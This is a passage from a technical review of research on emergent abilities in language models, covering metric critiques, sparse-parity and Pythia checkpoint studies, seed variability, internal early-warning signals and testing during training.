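Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability on the right answer and the Brier score, and the threshold remained. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but they argue that this improvement didn't reflect knowledge of the answers. A model that ignores the question can improve its average Brier score from 1.5 to 0.75 by putting 25% on each of four equally common answers instead of 100% on option A. Only a score below 0.75 is evidence of knowledge,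 and the models scored that low only after the threshold.

The same objection may undercut the LaMDA evidence. Du and colleagues suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided their Brier scores by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model scored better than assigning equal probability to every option on the four tasks shown, and the smaller models' smooth improvement was not progress on the task.

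This is the closest evidence to parity from the language models considered so far, because it follows individual models through training and finds a flat stretch under a continuous metric. But the scores climbed gradually after the threshold, so the finding supports unpredictability more than sharpness. Du and colleagues did not try continuous metrics on the word problems, so compounding remains a possible explanation there. The models' overall loss also fell throughout, whereas in parity the loss was flat too. Overall loss averages over all kinds of text, so it could fall while the loss on one skill stayed flat. Du and colleagues did not look inside the models for hidden progress. The figure of 2.2 is specific to their training text and tokenizer.

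In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) make several further criticisms of the mirage paper, including that token edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and a model that answers 2,724 is only one edit away but wrong by 7,000. This is a fair objection to using the metric to measure skill. It matters less for Schaeffer and colleagues' argument, which needs a score that tracks per-token error, whether or not it also tracks understanding.

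They also object that the plots from the larger test set use a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gentle. But the compounding formula predicts a steep rise on an ordinary axis, and Schaeffer and colleagues claim that this rise follows from smooth underlying changes. The objection therefore applies to their statement that emergent abilities "evaporate", rather than to that claim. A stronger objection is that Schaeffer and colleagues say their model matches the data "qualitatively" but report no measure of fit.

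A third criticism concerns the emergence score used to search BIG-Bench. The score divides the range of a model family's results by the typical change from one model size to the next. A family whose four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% gets only 8.5, despite the obvious jump. Berti and colleagues say that Schaeffer and colleagues required a score above 100, although the 2023 preprint does not state such a cut-off. Either way, the 92% figure is unaffected because it comes from the hand-annotated list.

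The survey's most serious challenge to the artifact argument is that scores on four tasks jumped even under metrics that give partial credit: modular arithmetic, naming chemical elements, translating French into English and transcribing words into phonetic symbols. One possible answer, from Schaeffer and colleagues' paper, is that a metric can give partial credit and still make steady improvement look abrupt. Their appendix shows that ROUGE-L-Sum, a score based on the words that two texts share in the same order, drops steeply when per-token error rises from 5% to 10%. BLEU, a common translation score that Berti and colleagues cite for the French example, rewards matching runs of up to four words, so it also compounds errors to some extent. Settling these cases would require the probabilities that the models gave to each correct token.

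## Forecasting and detecting new abilities in language models, 2024–2026

Wei and colleagues compared finished models, so their results can't show what happened inside any one model before an ability appeared. To look for the parity pattern in a language model, researchers need checkpoints, copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Goel co-wrote two studies in 2024 that used checkpoints to follow small transformers, and in 2026 a group at New York University did the same with a public family of language models.

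### Two studies of learning in stages

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences generated by Markov chains, where the odds for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Each sequence had its own odds, so the network had to estimate them from the symbols so far. After the sequence A B A B A A B A, a network that only counts symbols favours A, which has appeared five times to B's three. B is the better prediction, and a network can reach it by checking what followed each earlier A, which was B three times and A once.

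The transformers learned these two methods in that order. Loss fell quickly to the level that counting achieves, stayed nearly flat for a long time, and then fell quickly again as the better method replaced counting. Counting seems to have caused part of the delay, because networks learned much faster from sequences in which the counts carried no information.

Shortly before the second drop, the first layer began to favour symbols an odd number of places back, although only the symbol one place back is useful. Theoretical analysis of a simplified version of the network had predicted this pattern. The pattern is a precursor, but it appears late, and nobody would have looked for it without the theory. In their review of earlier work, Edelman and colleagues cite the parity paper as an example of a phase transition, and soon afterwards cite Schaeffer and colleagues' warning that apparent jumps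 can turn out to be continuous, but they don't discuss how the two are related.

In Goel's other 2024 study, *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues returned to sparse parity, with 6 hidden positions out of 100. They trained a large "teacher" network, then trained a "student" 500 times narrower on the teacher's answers. The teacher's accuracy jumped between about 9.7 and 10.8 million steps. A student reached 100% accuracy if it learned first from a checkpoint in the middle of the jump and then from the finished teacher, but not if the first checkpoint came from the start or end of the jump.

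The half-trained teacher's answers correlate with the individual hidden bits. This correlation fades as the teacher finishes learning, because correct parity answers don't correlate with individual bits. Anyone could detect the correlation by checking all 100 positions, without knowing which ones matter. But it becomes strong only during the jump, so it gives little or no advance warning.

Panigrahi and colleagues saw similar stages when they trained BERT, a model that fills in missing words, on Wikipedia and books. Its loss barely moved, then dropped rapidly, then declined slowly. Its reliance on immediately neighbouring words peaked midway through the rapid drop, so here too the sign coincided with the drop. BERT then made more use of longer context.

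### Sudden abilities in the Pythia models

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each. The main task was to finish copying a string of numbers. The others were to complete a word that had appeared earlier in the text, to continue a numbered list, and to work out which of two named people a sentence was about to mention. They counted an ability as present if the model's most likely next token was correct.

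All ten runs at 160 million and at 410 million weights learned to copy the string, while some of the smaller models never did. The successful runs learned it at very different times, though larger models learned it earlier on average. In one run at 410 million weights, the model's probability for the right token stayed near zero for most of training and then rose sharply to about 0.6, according to the accompanying post, *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026). Probability is a continuous metric, so pass/fail scoring can't explain that jump.

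A plot of probability could still hide an earlier improvement in loss. A rise from one in a million to one in a thousand is barely visible on the plot, but it halves the loss on that token. Each of the main curves also comes from a single prompt. Within one run, different prompts for the same task began to work at different times, so a benchmark score averaged over many prompts would rise more gradually than any one of these curves.

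To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that had the ability with the one just before it. A transformer has many attention heads, and each sets how much every position draws on each earlier position. The researchers ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded each head's attention pattern. Then they ran the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint, replacing one head's pattern at a time with its pattern from the later checkpoint, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

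Transplanting the patterns of the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the improvement. Two of the heads in the copying task had roles that were easy to understand. One attended to the previous token, and the other found the token to copy. The rest of the earlier model could evidently already use the transplanted patterns, so the model mainly lacked the patterns themselves.

This is an abrupt internal change that coincides with the jump. Hidden progress would be a gradual change during the flat stretch before it. Baherwani and colleagues don't report one for any of the tasks, but they didn't look for one by following the weights across the whole plateau, as the parity researchers did. The Pythia results therefore show the same plateau and jump as the parity results but don't test for hidden progress. The checkpoints are also 1,000 steps apart for most of training, so a change that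 took several hundred steps would look instantaneous.

### A task made of sparse parities

Baherwani and colleagues then trained small transformers on an artificial task made up of sparse parities. The network receives 16 random bits and has to produce 16 more. Each output bit is the parity of its own fixed set of three input bits. The network has to find each set among 560 possibilities. Baherwani and colleagues cite none of Goel's papers, so the comparison with her work is an inference.

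A one-layer transformer with eight heads learned the output bits one at a time, in an order that varied between seeds. The loss on each bit stayed flat and then dropped abruptly. During one of these drops, two heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to concentrating it on the right inputs within about 500 steps.

When the researchers pushed every head toward the correct inputs, the plateaus vanished and the network learned almost immediately. With eight relevant inputs per output instead of three, an ordinary network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but one with this help finished in under 1,000. The ordinary network therefore spends most of the wait finding the relevant positions, as in the 2022 experiment.

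Their measure of attention could easily have missed slow progress. They tracked entropy, which is highest when a head attends equally to everything. If a head gave each of the three relevant bits one and a half times as much attention as each of the other 13, the difference would be clear to anyone who knew which bits to check, but entropy would be only about 0.5% below its maximum. The abrupt fall in entropy is therefore compatible with either gradual or sudden progress.

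How a network was enlarged also mattered. More attention heads helped even when the researchers made each head smaller to keep the total width the same, and Panigrahi and colleagues likewise found that extra heads sped up learning of sparse parity more than larger heads did. Extra layers hurt, and networks with 8 or 12 layers failed to solve the task in 10,000 steps. A forecast based only on the number of weights would not account for this difference. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to language models with more than a billion weights, or to more complex abilities than copying and list completion.

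### Forecasts when runs disagree

If an ability can appear in one run and not in another of the same size, there may be no single size at which it emerges. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, argue that many apparent jumps come from a gradual change in the odds. One of them, Sham Kakade, also co-wrote the parity paper. An invented example shows how this works. Suppose every run scores either 95% or 5%, and larger models are more likely to succeed:

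| Model size | Chance of success | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 14% | 5% |
| Medium | 30% | 32% | 5% |
| Large | 60% | 59% | 95% |
| Very large | 90% | 86% | 95% |

The average across runs rises steadily with model size, but no single run follows it, as with the lucky neurons in the parity networks. A developer who trains one model of each size will probably see a jump, but the size at which it appears depends partly on luck.

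Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in transformers trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit ones. They trained networks of each size with 200 random seeds. At many sizes, the runs fell into a successful group and an unsuccessful one. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, while the most common score jumped. Successful runs first appeared suddenly, at three layers or two attention heads, but most runs didn't succeed until the networks were larger. The two groups remained when the researchers scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, so pass/fail scoring didn't cause the split.

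Because training a large language model hundreds of times would be too expensive, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, an open language model, reset its final attention layer and output layer to random values 80 times, and retrained each copy on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU, copies with 500 million weights split into a group with accuracy near 0% and a group at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-weight copies all scored around 25% or better. Loss on the questions also split into groups. The split was largely between models that gave valid multiple-choice answers and models that didn't, so it is weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning.

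Another of their experiments resembles the shortcut results. Small transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules, one based on grammatical structure and a simpler one based on word order. On sentences where the rules give different results, most six-layer transformers scored 100% and some scored 0%. Researchers could not have distinguished the two groups by their scores on familiar sentences.

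A handful of trial runs can therefore mislead forecasters. If an ability has a one in ten chance of appearing at a given size, it will be absent from all three of three runs 73% of the time. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a forecast has to cover both the chance that a run succeeds and how well a successful run performs. For many abilities, results may vary less between runs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that abilities generally emerge at similar stages across seeds, though some runs differ substantially.

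A model's total loss can also fall smoothly while the model learns hundreds of things abruptly, if the jumps happen at different times. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) developed a way to separate these events. They use a run's checkpoints to identify the directions of weight change in which the loss has the highest curvature. They then estimate how much movement in each direction changed the loss on each example, and group the examples whose losses change together.

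They tried it on a transformer with nine million weights that was learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the examples by their ordinary loss curves mostly separated them by digit position, and no group had more than 51% of its sums involve carrying a one. The new method produced a group in which 97% did. In a model with 40 million weights trained on Wikipedia, the method found groups that matched points of grammar, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

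Many of these breakthroughs are sudden only along one direction of weight change, while the ordinary loss on the same examples stays smooth, so they are not evidence that a test score would jump. The method also chooses its directions using checkpoints from the whole run, including the last one, so for now it is a way to reconstruct, after training, what a model learned and when. In the addition experiment, Kangaslahti and colleagues measured the loss every 20 steps, which they acknowledge may be infeasible for large models.

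A more direct way to forecast an ability is to make it appear early. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned existing models, meaning they trained them further on examples of one task. The ability then emerged in weaker models than it otherwise would, and the amount of fine-tuning data determined how far the threshold moved. They fitted a curve, which they call an emergence law, to this shift and extrapolated it to models that see only a few examples in the prompt. Barez and colleagues report that the method works for models trained with up to four times as much computation as those used to fit the curve.

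That warning is useful, but it falls short of the tenfold increase in Barak's argument about unforeseeable abilities. It also requires someone to name the ability beforehand and collect examples of it. If the odds change gradually, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, forecasts should probably give a range instead of a single threshold.

### Signals inside the network

An internal measure could give warning of a new ability even when every score is flat. The parity researchers' measure, the furthest distance that any weight has moved, can be computed without knowing the answer, but the best-known later measures can't. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, applied the parity paper's idea of hidden progress to grokking, in which a network soon gets its training examples right but keeps failing on new ones until its accuracy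 on them jumps much later.

Their network learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed prime. They took the finished network apart and found that it did this with trigonometry, using waves of a few particular frequencies. They then calculated two measures at earlier checkpoints, and both changed continuously before the jump. Restricted loss is the network's error after the researchers remove all but the important frequencies, so it tests the trigonometric method on its own. Excluded loss is the error after they remove only the important frequencies, so it tests how well the network does without that method.

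This is stronger evidence about the mechanism than weight movement, because it tracks the method that later produces the right answers. But nobody can calculate either measure until they know which frequencies matter, and Nanda and colleagues learned that from the finished network. Weight movement can be measured from the first step, but it would only indicate that the network is learning something. A language model develops many skills at once, so the weight that has moved furthest would probably be weak evidence about any particular one.

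*Feature Lottery?* (2026) illustrates the same difficulty in an image model. An internal signal that uses no labels diverged from its normal course about eight epochs (passes through the training data) before accuracy did. The model then improved in one case and got worse in another, so the signal warned of a change but not its direction. The researchers chose the alarm thresholds after the runs and used only one random seed per condition.

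There is some evidence that language models change internally before their measured abilities improve. Barez and colleagues describe some models that developed attention to grammatical structure before their scores on a grammar test improved, and others that formed circuits for recalling facts while their factual knowledge was still on a plateau. They also cite small controlled experiments in which many attention heads slowly developed copying-like behaviour and their combined effect produced a sharp transition. These cases are closer to hidden progress than the Pythia results are.

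However, Barez and colleagues say that nearly all the evidence for such early-warning signals was found after the fact, and that the signals need to be tested on future outcomes before anyone can rely on them. Researchers nearly always study the finished mechanism, decide what to measure, and then check old checkpoints. A signal chosen because it preceded one known jump may not precede the next, and studying only runs in which an ability appeared doesn't show how often the signal would give a false alarm.

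*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) is an exception. It forecasts when an ability will appear in each seed, with a margin of uncertainty, and the researchers tested the frozen system blind. The system raised no false alarms in 18 runs where they had prevented the ability from developing by withholding data or changing the network's design, but so small a sample is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 15%. Only a precursor in the network's internal circuitry gave early warning, and the researchers report several failed predictions. The work is a real advance on retrospective evidence, but it doesn't establish that anyone can forecast an ability whose circuitry is unknown.

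### Testing during training

Until forecasts of this kind work for large models, developers have to rely heavily on repeated testing. The studies above suggest ways to do this, but none evaluated them as a complete procedure.

A test result applies to the checkpoint tested and may soon be out of date. In Pythia, abilities that were absent at one checkpoint were present at the next, and for most of training the checkpoints were less than 1% of the run apart. A model tested only halfway through training and at the end could have an ability for a long time before anyone noticed.

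The score should be specific to the ability and give partial credit, preferably by using the loss on the right answer, and it should be recorded for each prompt as well as on average. Barez and colleagues give the example of measuring how much a model benefits from earlier text by subtracting its loss on the 50th token from its loss on the 500th. This difference changed abruptly during a narrow part of training, when the total loss showed only a small bump. The prompts also need to vary, since a model can do well on familiar inputs with a brittle shortcut.

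A failed test is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability if the model still fails after fine-tuning. Snell and colleagues' results suggest that modest extra training can bring out an ability that ordinary prompting doesn't reveal, and the transplants in Pythia show that a model can fail mainly because a small set of heads lacks the right attention patterns. Training smaller models from many seeds can help estimate the odds that an ability emerges, which can't be estimated from a single large run.

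Finally, developers need to decide beforehand what they will do with the results. Barez and colleagues propose a loop in which developers set an acceptable range for a chosen quantity, plan their response to a breach, and then monitor the quantity at each checkpoint. If it leaves that range, they intervene, for example by changing the training data or returning to an earlier checkpoint. They then test again, and keep testing as training continues in case the ability returns. Researchers have demonstrated individual steps, but no published system runs the whole loop at scale.
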